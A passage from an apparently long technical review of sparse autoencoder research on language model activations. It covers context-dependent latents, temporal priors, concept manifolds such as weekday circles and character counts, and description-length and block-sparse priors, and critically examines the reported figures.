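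The context-binding latents are the strangest, because what they track changes from text to text. One pair in layer 12 alternated between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the activations towards one latent or the other while Gemma continued a text. A language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the earlier passages where the first latent was active or those where the second was. For the best pairs, more than three quarters of the changes in the verdict went in the intended direction. Among the highest-scoring pairs, the verdict was uncertain in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

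Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a continuation of an article about a casino will resemble the rest of the article whatever the latents mean. The experiment still suggests that a direction's meaning can depend on the text, as the meanings of "the former" and "the latter" do. No global label would be right for such a latent. This is a problem for monosemanticity, and making the latent fire less often would not solve it.

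### A dense concept that people can read

A concept can always be present, vary in degree and still be easy to understand. Position is one such concept, since "how far into the paragraph this token is" is a single familiar quantity. Sun and colleagues point out that a model always needs positional information, for example to judge when a full stop is due. One of their paragraph latents was unaffected by extra line breaks that they inserted for formatting, so it seems to track the actual paragraphs.

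Interpreting such a latent means looking at how strongly it activates. The usual interpretability tests check which passages activate a latent, which is nearly pointless when the latent is always active. A better test would be whether a person who knows the label can rank several tokens by activation strength. The position latents might not do very well on this test. Sun and colleagues accepted a rank correlation of 0.4 with distance from a boundary, which accounts for only 16 percent of the variance in the ranks. Their sentence and paragraph latents were also hard to tell apart, since a line break usually follows a full stop.

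Dense signals do add to a reader's work, because they can ignore the thousands of latents that are off but have to consider every variable that is always on. Ten always-on variables would be manageable if they had good names, but a hundred would be tiring even if each one were clear.

### What the SAE objective assumes about neighbouring tokens

Dense latents are a small part of the dictionary. A broader objection is that SAEs process each token separately, although a language model's activations carry information from earlier tokens.

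Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, applied the Bayesian reading of the sparsity penalty to a whole text. The total penalty on a text is the sum of the penalties on its tokens. Since the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior, adding penalties amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto e^{-\lambda R(z_1)} \times e^{-\lambda R(z_2)} \times \dots \times e^{-\lambda R(z_T)},$$

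where $z_t$ is the code for token $t$ and $R$ is the penalty. Every token contributes the same factor, and no factor depends on any other token. The prior therefore treats the codes as independent draws from one distribution, and the L0 has the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end. TopK, with its fixed L0, imposes this most strictly.

For example, the penalty is the same whether a cooking latent fires on 100 consecutive tokens of a recipe or on 100 tokens scattered across unrelated documents, even though a person would find the first pattern far more plausible.

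This describes the objective correctly, but it is a weaker guide to the codes that trained SAEs produce. Even if the prior treats tokens as independent, the data can make their codes similar. If the activations in a recipe all contain a cooking direction, a cooking latent can fire on all of them. JumpReLU and BatchTopK also let the L0 vary between tokens, so it can rise through a text. SAEs can still find steady features, though the prior doesn't help them do so.

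### Whether later activations contain more concepts

Lubana and colleagues also measured how activations change through a text in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the activations at the same position in many texts, scaled them to length 1, and estimated how many dimensions they occupied:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[(x_t \cdot x'_t)^2]},$$

where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ come from two different texts. If the activations are spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d_t$ equals $k$. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. Lubana and colleagues conclude that activations become denser and that later tokens need more concepts to explain them.

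That conclusion doesn't follow, because the measurement compares texts with one another and doesn't count the concepts in any single text. Suppose exactly one feature is active at every position. Early on it is one of 10 equally common features, because most texts begin in similar ways, and later it is one of 1,000. If the features are perpendicular, $d_t$ rises from 10 to 1,000 while the L0 stays at 1. Training an SAE whose L0 can vary and counting the active latents at each position would be a more direct test. An abstract with the same main title, *Priors in Time*, reports that SAEs recover concepts and reconstruct activations less well as a text goes on. More concepts per token could cause this, but so could a greater variety of rare ones.

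Lubana and colleagues also tested how much of an activation they could rebuild as a weighted sum of earlier activations in the same text. Using 500 preceding tokens, they could rebuild up to 80 percent of the variance. By chance, 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would capture only about 22 percent of a typical vector, so activations do share a lot with their context.

But the method fits the weights to the activation it rebuilds, so the 80 percent figure doesn't measure how well earlier activations predict the current one. Repeated words probably raise the figure too, since after 500 tokens of English, the activation for "the" can draw on dozens of earlier activations for the same word. When Lubana and colleagues trained a module to produce activations from the context alone, it explained 29 to 40 percent of the variance.

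### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues built a tool called *Temporal Feature Analysis* that separates the information an activation shares with its context from what the current token adds. For each token it works as follows:

1. It encodes the current activation and all the earlier ones using a shared dictionary $D$.
2. An attention layer, like those inside language models, compares the current token with the earlier ones and gives each earlier token a weight. The weighted average of their codes is the *predictable code*, $z_p$.
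3. It subtracts the predictable part, $Dz_p$, from the activation.
4. A TopK or BatchTopK rule describes the remainder with a few active latents, which form the *novel code*, $z_n$.
5. The sum $D(z_p + z_n)$ is the reconstruction, and training adjusts all the parts together to reduce its error.

In a recipe, the predictable code for the word "flour" might contain cooking, instructions and English, and the novel code might contain the flour.

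Only the novel code has to be sparse, and it is the only part still assumed to be independent over time, though Lubana and colleagues concede that the remainders may be correlated as well. The predictable code uses about 2,000 dictionary entries on a typical text, far too many to read as a list, but its effective rank across a text is only about 20 to 30. A rank of 25 means that 25 patterns, each involving many latents, can reproduce the predictable codes of all the tokens. This makes the code simple in a way that L0 doesn't measure. But the patterns can differ from text to text, and nobody has named them yet.

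The method reconstructed activations about as accurately as ordinary SAEs, explaining 79 percent of the variance on web text. The predictable part made up about 80 percent of the reconstruction's size on that text but explained only 17 percent of the variance on its own, compared with 66 percent for the novel part. Much of the predictable part apparently hardly changes from token to token. Most of the variation is in the novel part, which has a sparse code, so the 80 percent figure is weaker evidence against the sparsity assumption than it first appears.

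### Stories, ambiguous sentences and dialogue

The clearest results come from stories. Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with sudden changes of event and mark the boundaries between events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event. Novel codes and ordinary SAE codes had low similarity whether or not the tokens shared an event. Clustering the tokens by their SAE codes mostly grouped occurrences of the same word.

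Averaging explains some of this, because a weighted average of earlier codes changes slowly however the text is organized. Even if successive codes were all perpendicular, a plain average of 20 of them would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the average of 21. But averaging alone would not put the boundaries in the right places, so the attention layer must have learned to use mainly tokens from the current event.

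The results on *garden-path sentences* are weaker. These sentences initially mislead readers, as "The old man the boat" does until it becomes clear that "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 of them with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". Similarities between the predictable codes for the subject, verb and object were almost the same in both versions, while those between SAE codes changed. They take this as a sign that the predictable code reflects the correct parse, but a code that contained no grammar would give the same result. Gemma also processes text from left to right, so its activation on "man" can't depend on "the boat".

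The dialogue experiment used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations with a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, although the tools had been trained on the original model. In a two-dimensional map of the predictable codes, the user's and the assistant's tokens formed separate regions, and each conversation followed a smooth path. SAE codes produced jagged paths and little separation. The averaging would again contribute to the smoothness, but not to the separation between speakers.

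Only one experiment tested whether the model uses the predictable part. Gemma read words generated by a random walk on a three-by-three grid with a word at each point. After enough steps it began to predict neighbouring words, and a map of the predictable codes showed the grid. Editing the predictable part to move the model to a different point correctly changed its predictions for 4 of the 9 points. The same edits with SAE codes essentially never worked.

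### Keeping slow information in a sparse code

Several later methods try to capture context without a dense code. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) set aside 20 percent of the latents for high-level information. An extra loss term pushes those latents towards similar values on neighbouring tokens and different values in other texts. All latents stay sparse. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs were much better than ordinary ones for predicting the subject of an exam question, and about as good for predicting parts of speech.

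Their method fixes in advance how many latents will be slow. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide for each latent. Each one has a state $h$ that combines its previous state with its new activation $a$:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)a_t.$$

The decoder reads the states instead of the new activations. A latent with $\lambda = 0$ has no memory, and one with $\lambda$ near 1 changes slowly. The SAE learns $\lambda$ along with its other parameters, and the sparsity rule applies only to the new activations.

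Most latents were fast. In Pythia 160M the median $\lambda$ was about 0.13, so the median latent kept only about 13 percent of its state after one token. Even the slowest example that Luo and colleagues give for Gemma has a $\lambda$ of 0.918, which halves the state every eight tokens. Yet they found that slow latents retained signs of a malicious instruction for up to 350 tokens after it ended. With $\lambda$ at 0.918, almost none of the original state would be left by then. Luo and colleagues suggest that the same latents also keep firing on later tokens, which must account for nearly all of the signal at that distance. The language model itself would then be carrying the information forward.

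They also compared their method with Temporal Feature Analysis, training both on the same number of tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, their method explained 73 percent of the variance, the same as an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, while Temporal Feature Analysis explained 62 percent. Temporal Feature Analysis's attention layer added more than a billion parameters, while their persistence values added 16,384. Its novel codes were also less interpretable than ordinary latents in an automated test. Lubana and colleagues had found no such loss of reconstruction accuracy, but they stress that they did little tuning and that training can be unstable, so the comparison may not show Temporal Feature Analysis at its best.

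The states are less sparse than the new activations. On Gemma, an average token has about 23 new activations but 560 nonzero states, most of them small values left over from earlier tokens. When the decoder used only the 20 largest states, it explained 69 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK under the same limit and 29 percent for Temporal Feature Analysis. A long memory therefore doesn't require a dense description of each token.

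A control experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that ordinary SAE codes already contain much of the contextual information, spread over many tokens. A classifier had to identify the topic of each token in a text that switched between topics. Its score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 with ordinary BatchTopK codes. It rose to 0.91 with a running average of the same codes at $\lambda = 0.9$, higher than the 0.83 that their own method reached with all its latents. Someone who only wants to know the topic may therefore not need a new prior, although the running average reconstructed individual tokens poorly.

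In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an SAE on the mean activation over each turn of a conversation with Qwen 2.5 7B. Their SAE used about 128 latents for a whole turn, whereas a standard SAE used that many for every token.

In one example, the model had given 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. Latents for wrong answers to number puzzles were active in the turn-averaged SAE, while the strongest latents in the standard SAE concerned digits and arithmetic. Der and colleagues picked their examples by hand to show the contrast, so we can't tell from them how often it occurs.

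Averaging discards the detail of individual words, and the turn-averaged SAE reconstructed single tokens worse than an output of all zeros would. A combined version, in which half the latents were also trained to reconstruct the averages, had nearly the same error on single tokens as the standard SAE (0.167 compared with 0.162). To a reader, a topic that lasts for 300 tokens is one fact about the text, but it adds 300 to the number of active latents in a token-by-token description.

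## Concepts that vary continuously

Temperature, age and colour take values along a range, whereas a topic is either present or absent at a given point in a text. A model may represent a continuous concept as a *concept manifold* instead of a single direction. A concept manifold is a low-dimensional, often curved region of activation space along which the concept varies continuously. SAEs usually describe one manifold with several latents, and a person may no longer recognize the concept from them.

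### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They sorted the latents of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B into groups with similar directions, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. One group's reconstructions placed the days of the week in order around a circle. Other groups did the same for the months and, in GPT-2, for the years of the twentieth century.

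A circle and a latitude-longitude pair both take up two dimensions, but a model could store latitude and longitude as two separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a multi-dimensional feature *irreducible* only if no rotation splits it into two independent parts or two parts that never occur together. A circle of radius 1 is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other. If one is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8.

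They scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents on approximate versions of the two conditions, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few of the other high-scoring groups interpretable, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

### Displaying a circle and using it

A model's representations of the days of the week could lie on a circle just because of patterns in the training text, without the model using the circle for anything. GPT-2 has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", about as many as it would get by guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B 29.

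In these two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The models therefore use the circle to identify which day a question is about.

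A model can represent months in a circle without finding the answer by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later turns 14 into February. When they copied the part of an activation that encodes the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying that part from a question about months into an addition prompt usually made the model output the sum, and never a month. The model also represented 3 and 15 differently at this stage, although both lead to March and would be at the same point on a circle of months.

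The model does use circles to add, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, like the last digit of a decimal number. Someone who saw the months arranged in a ring would probably guess the wrong algorithm.

It is also doubtful that points between the days on the circle represent times between them. Engels and colleagues noticed that the seven days sit at separate points with nothing between them, but that "very early" on a day shifts its position slightly towards the previous day, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the train time the model predicted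 by at most about a minute, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between the days. When Gupta and colleagues moved early-layer activations steadily around the circle, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. It changed smoothly only when they intervened close to the output.

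These results favour the view that the days of the week are seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. They are much weaker evidence about continuous concepts in general, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday for a model to represent. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts such as colour for later work.

### Counting characters

A task with many closely spaced values gives a better example of a model computing with a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, the lines hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs 10, so the model should start a new line. Its input contains tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the character count itself.

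The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. Removing this six-dimensional subspace substantially harmed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the part of the activation in this subspace with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The curve matters to the computation because the model has to compare the current count with the line width. An attention head, a component that compares tokens by multiplying their vectors, rotates one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version, a count of $i$ lies at an angle of $i$ degrees on a circle and a width of $k$ at $k$ degrees. If the head turns the count forward by 5 degrees, the product of the two vectors is

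$$\cos(i + 5 - k),$$

which is largest when the line is 5 characters short of its limit, whatever the limit is. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the product would be $ik$, which just keeps growing. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate of the remaining space.

This is stronger evidence than the weekday circle, because the experiments show that the model uses the curve and the rotation explains why a single direction wouldn't be enough. A linear probe, which is an ordinary test, explained 98.5 percent of the variance in the count, and that result could easily mislead someone into thinking that the model stores the count along a line.

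### Temperatures, colours and years

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for manifolds at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences that varied mainly in one concept, such as "Today it's 72 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Temperatures and ages lay along lines that were often curved, years lay along a helix, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with similar values close together.

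They also steered the model by moving an activation in small steps from the average for one range of values to the average for the next. As the temperature rose, the words the model favoured after "which is" changed smoothly from "freezing" to "burning".

The smoothness is weaker evidence than it seems. The path goes through the averages for real temperatures in order, so it would produce sensible words at those points even if the space between them meant nothing. But real temperatures exist between those points, which isn't true of weekdays. Unlike the line-breaking study, the experiment doesn't identify a computation, but it does make it likely that the model uses an activation's location on these manifolds.

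### What a sparse dictionary does to a circle

Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1. An SAE with four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, can reconstruct every point with at most two of them active. Most points lie between two latents, whose strengths then add up to more than 1. If $n$ evenly spaced latents are $\delta = 2\pi/n$ apart and the SAE reconstructs each point exactly from its two neighbours, the average L1 penalty, leaving out $\lambda$, is

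$$\frac{2\tan(\delta/2)}{\delta}.$$

The penalty is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. The reconstruction is perfect in every case, so the extra latents reduce the penalty without adding any information about the activation.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and saw this happen. With more latents, each one fired on a narrower arc and the loss fell slightly. The loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents, and for some hollow spheres in higher dimensions it kept falling up to at least 10,000.

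Latents used for narrower arcs are not available for rarer features. For example, if a manifold is present on 10 percent of tokens and one more latent reduces the loss there by 0.0001, the average loss over all tokens falls by 0.00001. A latent for a feature that appears once in a million tokens reduces the average loss by only about 0.000001, even if it removes an error of 1 each time. The narrower arc reduces the average loss ten times as much, so training would favour it.

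Michaud and colleagues turned this trade-off into a model. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

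With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where just the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs waste latents like this is an open question, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the latents of public Gemma SAEs fire. This seems to be a mistake, because the firing rates fell roughly as $i^{-0.57}$ to $i^{-0.74}$, which makes $\alpha$ negative under their formula. A negative $\alpha$ would put SAEs in the regime that avoids this waste, though tiling could itself distort the firing rates.

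Their most reassuring result is that when the feature's strength varied as well as its angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, or four for a circle. A likely reason is that a fixed threshold can't pick out the same arc at every strength. A latent that fires when its reading exceeds 0.9 covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1 and 63 degrees at radius 2, but never fires at radius 0.5. Strength does vary in real models, including on the weekday circle. But the experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Scaling an activation need not change which latents TopK selects, so the result may not extend to TopK SAEs.

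Gurnee and colleagues address the worry about wasted latents. Only ten of the 10 million latents in their main dictionary represented the character count, and dictionaries of other sizes divided the curve in much the same way. They did see some splitting by line width. They suggest that the start of the line fixes where the first latent goes, and a circle has no such starting point.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

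Bhalla and colleagues give a more general account of how SAEs treat manifolds. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each manifold that is present:

$$x = m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + \dots$$

A model's representation of a sentence about a cold Tuesday might combine a point on the temperature curve with a point on the weekday circle. Only a few of the many such manifolds are present at once. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this description reduces to the usual linear representation hypothesis.

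An SAE *captures* a manifold if a fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it, and the group has no more latents than the number of dimensions in the subspace the manifold occupies. Otherwise the SAE *tiles* the manifold, using different latents in different regions. Tiling has two forms, *shattering* and *dilution*.

| Arrangement | Number of latents | What happens as the concept's value changes |
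|---|---|---|
| Capture | Few | The same latents stay active and their strengths change |
| Shattering | Many | One latent switches off and another switches on |
| Dilution | Many | Overlapping groups of latents gradually replace one another |

They prove that capture is possible when the dictionary contains a suitable group of latents and its directions overlap little. For a circle, every pair of directions in the dictionary must have a cosine similarity below 1/3. The proof applies to an idealized encoder that can give latents negative strengths. An ordinary SAE allows only non-negative strengths, so two latents can reach only the points between their directions, which cover less than half of a circle centred on the origin. Capturing the whole circle takes at least three latents, so the definition is slightly too strict.

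To test the account, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations in 128 dimensions from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation combined four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of $k$ from 3 to 25. When $k$ was very low, the SAE shattered the manifolds, and unrelated manifolds shared latents. An intermediate $k$ captured the manifolds best. A high $k$ diluted them, with many redundant latents active at each point.

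The reported best $k$ is near 4, although the groups of latents were easiest to separate at a $k$ of about 8 to 16. The higher range makes more sense because the manifolds occupy between two and three dimensions on average, so four of them together need about ten active latents.

### Manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

For the real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how well the group reconstructed the activations. On average, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds instead of capturing them.

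Individual latents responded to limited ranges of a concept, and these ranges overlapped. On the weekday circle, different latents dominated near different days. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that tracked the decade.

The years example shows a limit of this test, since the final digit may be a separate feature rather than a fragment of a years manifold. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model uses a circle with a period of ten for addition. If a set of sentences varies in both the year and the final digit, a good reconstruction needs latents for both, and the result looks like dilution even if the SAE has separated them correctly.

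The comparison between SAEs is more convincing. Their dictionary directions matched only weakly, but their activity patterns along a particular manifold were very similar. Different SAEs apparently preserve the same manifold but divide it differently, as the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues did with artificial features in a plane. Some disagreement between SAEs may therefore be harmless if researchers interpret groups of latents instead of single ones.

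### Finding the group a latent belongs to

If several latents describe one concept, researchers have to identify which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions. This method can fail because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and latents that capture a manifold may be perpendicular.

Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents fire together or avoid each other, using the *Ising model* from physics. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a pattern of activity is

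$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. After controlling for the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For example, "flour" and "oven" latents may often fire together only because both appear in recipes. If a recipe latent explains this completely, their coupling is zero. Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture.

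The couplings clearly separated nine latents into their groups, three each for colours, days and temperature, while the similarity of their directions did not. A simpler measure, how often one latent fires when another does, worked about as well, so this small test doesn't show that the Ising model is necessary. When applied to a whole SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found an unexpected group for degrees of measurement uncertainty in scientific text, though nobody has tested whether the language model uses it.

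Negative couplings alone are not evidence of a continuous concept, because latents for distinct breeds such as labradors, poodles and beagles would also exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues check that each group occupies few dimensions, but three breeds at the corners of a triangle would also pass, since a triangle spans only two dimensions. They describe the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

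### Whether tiling loses anything

Defenders of SAEs can reply that tiling loses no information. If an SAE reconstructs activations accurately, its codes must still contain the manifold, as Bhalla and colleagues say. The ten character-count latents, with two or three active at a time, closely reproduced the averages for all 150 counts. Sparsity also still applies to concepts, since only a few manifolds are present at once in the model of activations as sums of manifolds.

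This reply is right that manifolds are evidence against assigning one latent to each concept, not against sparse concepts. But the reply doesn't show that concepts are sparse, because Bhalla and colleagues assume that few manifolds are present and say they aren't claiming that networks satisfy their model. In most cases, their SAEs also left more than a tenth of the variance unexplained, and that part may contain some fine detail of the manifolds.

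Tiling also makes the information harder to use. Suppose seven latents represent the days of the week as evenly spaced directions on a circle, and someone tries to change Monday to Thursday by turning on the Thursday latent at full strength without turning Monday off. The two directions are 154 degrees apart, so their sum is 0.45 times as long as either one and points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday. To change the day correctly, the person has to know about the whole group of latents.

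### When narrow detectors are harder to understand

People already divide some ranges into named parts. For weekdays, seven latents labelled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on are probably easier to read than an angle, and evidence from Gupta and colleagues suggests that they also describe the model better. Latents for a year's decade and final digit also match how people write dates. Tiling these ranges loses little except the order of the values, which readers already know.

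Character counts have no natural divisions. One latent fired at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, but a reader would prefer a single count, such as "42 characters". The latents are also hard to label from examples, because the tokens at those positions have nothing visible in common. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and understood them only after testing them on text with controlled line widths. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeats the study on open models, where automatic labels often missed the latents' role in counting.

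Explanations built from narrow detectors get more complicated when the model combines two continuous quantities. If ten latents describe the count and ten describe the line width, there are 100 possible interactions between them. The geometric explanation replaces these with one rule, that the head responds when the count is slightly below the width. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of the first description a "complexity tax". No published experiment seems to have measured this extra work with human readers. An experiment could give some people the active latents and others a single estimated count, then ask both groups to predict the line break.

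The single variable is simpler than a handful of latents only once someone has identified it. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned from the sparse latents which quantities the model represented and where, and then drew the curve. They could draw it because characters can be counted exactly. Formality and political bias have no exact unit of measurement, so a reader may have to rely on a handful of labelled latents until tools designed for manifolds can find these scales automatically.

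## Other priors on activations: description length, blocks and natural language

Counting active latents is a crude measure of how simple a description is. An active latent adds 1 to the L0 whether the dictionary has 16 latents or 16 million, although identifying it takes 4 bits in the small dictionary and about 24 in the large one. The L0 also counts each latent separately, even when several of them together only locate one point on a circle. Researchers have tried measuring the whole description in bits, counting groups of directions instead of single ones, and replacing the list of latents with a few paragraphs of English.

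### Counting bits

The *description length* of an activation is the number of bits needed to state it under a given code. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the idea to SAEs by imagining that someone uses one to send activations to a friend. The friend receives the dictionary once. For each token, the sender then transmits which latents are active and how strongly. If each strength takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $D$ latents, a token costs at most

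$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A dense code has a long description because it has many strengths to send. A wider dictionary also adds length, since each latent takes more bits to name, but doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per name. With 7-bit strengths and 25,000 latents, doubling the dictionary shortens the description if the L0 falls from 65 to 62.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three codes for GPT-2 small:

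| Code | Numbers sent per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| The raw activation | 768 | 5,376 |
| A public SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 13,993 |

They conclude that a reasonable SAE beats both extremes, but the last figure, 13,993, seems to be a mistake. Naming one of the $50{,}257^{128}$ possible texts takes 1,999 bits. The formula adds 7 bits for the strength, which gives 2,006, but 13,993 is 1,999 multiplied by 7. The SAE's code is still shorter, but it loses 7 percent of the variance, while the other two lose none.

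A dictionary also needs entries only for texts that occur. In a dataset of 8 billion activations, naming one takes 33 bits, so the one-latent code would take about 40 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE. The main obstacle is that the dictionary must also be sent, and each entry is an activation of 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the dictionary's bits because they become negligible when a fixed dictionary serves a large dataset. But they remain significant when the dictionary grows with the data, so a fair comparison has to count them.

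Ayonrinde and colleagues found support for the general idea when they trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Narrow, dense SAEs learned small fragments of digits, while the widest and sparsest ones learned something close to whole digits from the training set. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share, which is probably how a person would divide the digits.

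### Latents that make sense separately

A description can be short but unreadable, like a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, *independent additivity*: the explanation of several latents together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. For example, "big", "blue" and "ball" add up to "big blue ball". Otherwise a reader would have to study how latents interact, and 25,000 latents form about 312 million pairs.

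An SAE's decoder sums directions, so it meets this requirement for activations. It may not meet the requirement for meanings, because after absorption a reader can't tell what an inactive S latent means without knowing about the "short" latent.

If people should be able to understand latents separately, it makes sense to code them separately too. An on-off latent that fires on a share $p$ of inputs then costs an average of

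$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input. Suppose two features are each present on 10 percent of inputs. An SAE can learn one latent for each, or it can add a third latent for inputs with both and keep the other two off there. The table shows what each choice costs.

| How often both features occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
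|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 favours the combined latent whether or not the features usually occur together, while description length favours it only when they do. The description-length rule is sensible for red triangles.

The preference comes from coding the latents separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four cases, so a code that used the correlations between latents would need the same number of bits for either. Minimising description length with separate coding favours latents that are as independent as possible, which Olshausen and Field were already aiming for in 1996.

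Description length helps less with hierarchies, which break that independence. In the earlier example, words starting with S made up 10 percent of inputs and "short" made up 2 percent. Separate latents for the two features take 0.610 bits and absorption takes 0.544, so minimizing description length still favors absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code that sends the child latent only when its parent is active. This code is always the shortest option, but here it takes 0.541 bits and beats absorption by less than 0.003 bits. Such a small difference would probably have little effect on training, and Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length only to choose among SAEs that are already trained.

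### Blocks of directions

A code can also save bits by grouping directions. *Block sparsity* is the prior that only a few groups of directions are active at once, with any mixture allowed within an active group. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses this prior in *block-sparse featurizers*, which replace each SAE latent with a block of several directions. One block could represent the whole circle of weekdays.

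They start from the model described earlier, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few concept manifolds, and assume that each manifold lies in a small flat subspace. Their prior is called *spike-and-slab*. Each block is usually off, with all its coordinates at zero (the spike). When it is on, its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball (the slab). The most probable code under this prior minimizes

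$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active blocks}).$$

The penalty counts only active blocks because all positions inside the ball are equally probable. Turning on the weekday block increases the penalty, but moving from Monday to Thursday within it doesn't. The penalty per active block, $\lambda$, is higher if blocks are rarer or the ball is larger. The blocks are still independent of one another, so this prior, like the older one, doesn't account for the dependence between dogs and labradors.

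The featurizers select active blocks by comparing the blocks' *norms*, the lengths of their coordinate vectors. Rotating the axes inside a block could change its coordinates from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), but its norm would still be 1, so the choice of axes doesn't affect the selection. The coordinates can also be negative, which lets two directions cover a whole circle. A reader can use the norm to see how strongly a concept is present and the coordinates to see its value.

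Fel and colleagues built three versions:

- The Vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms.
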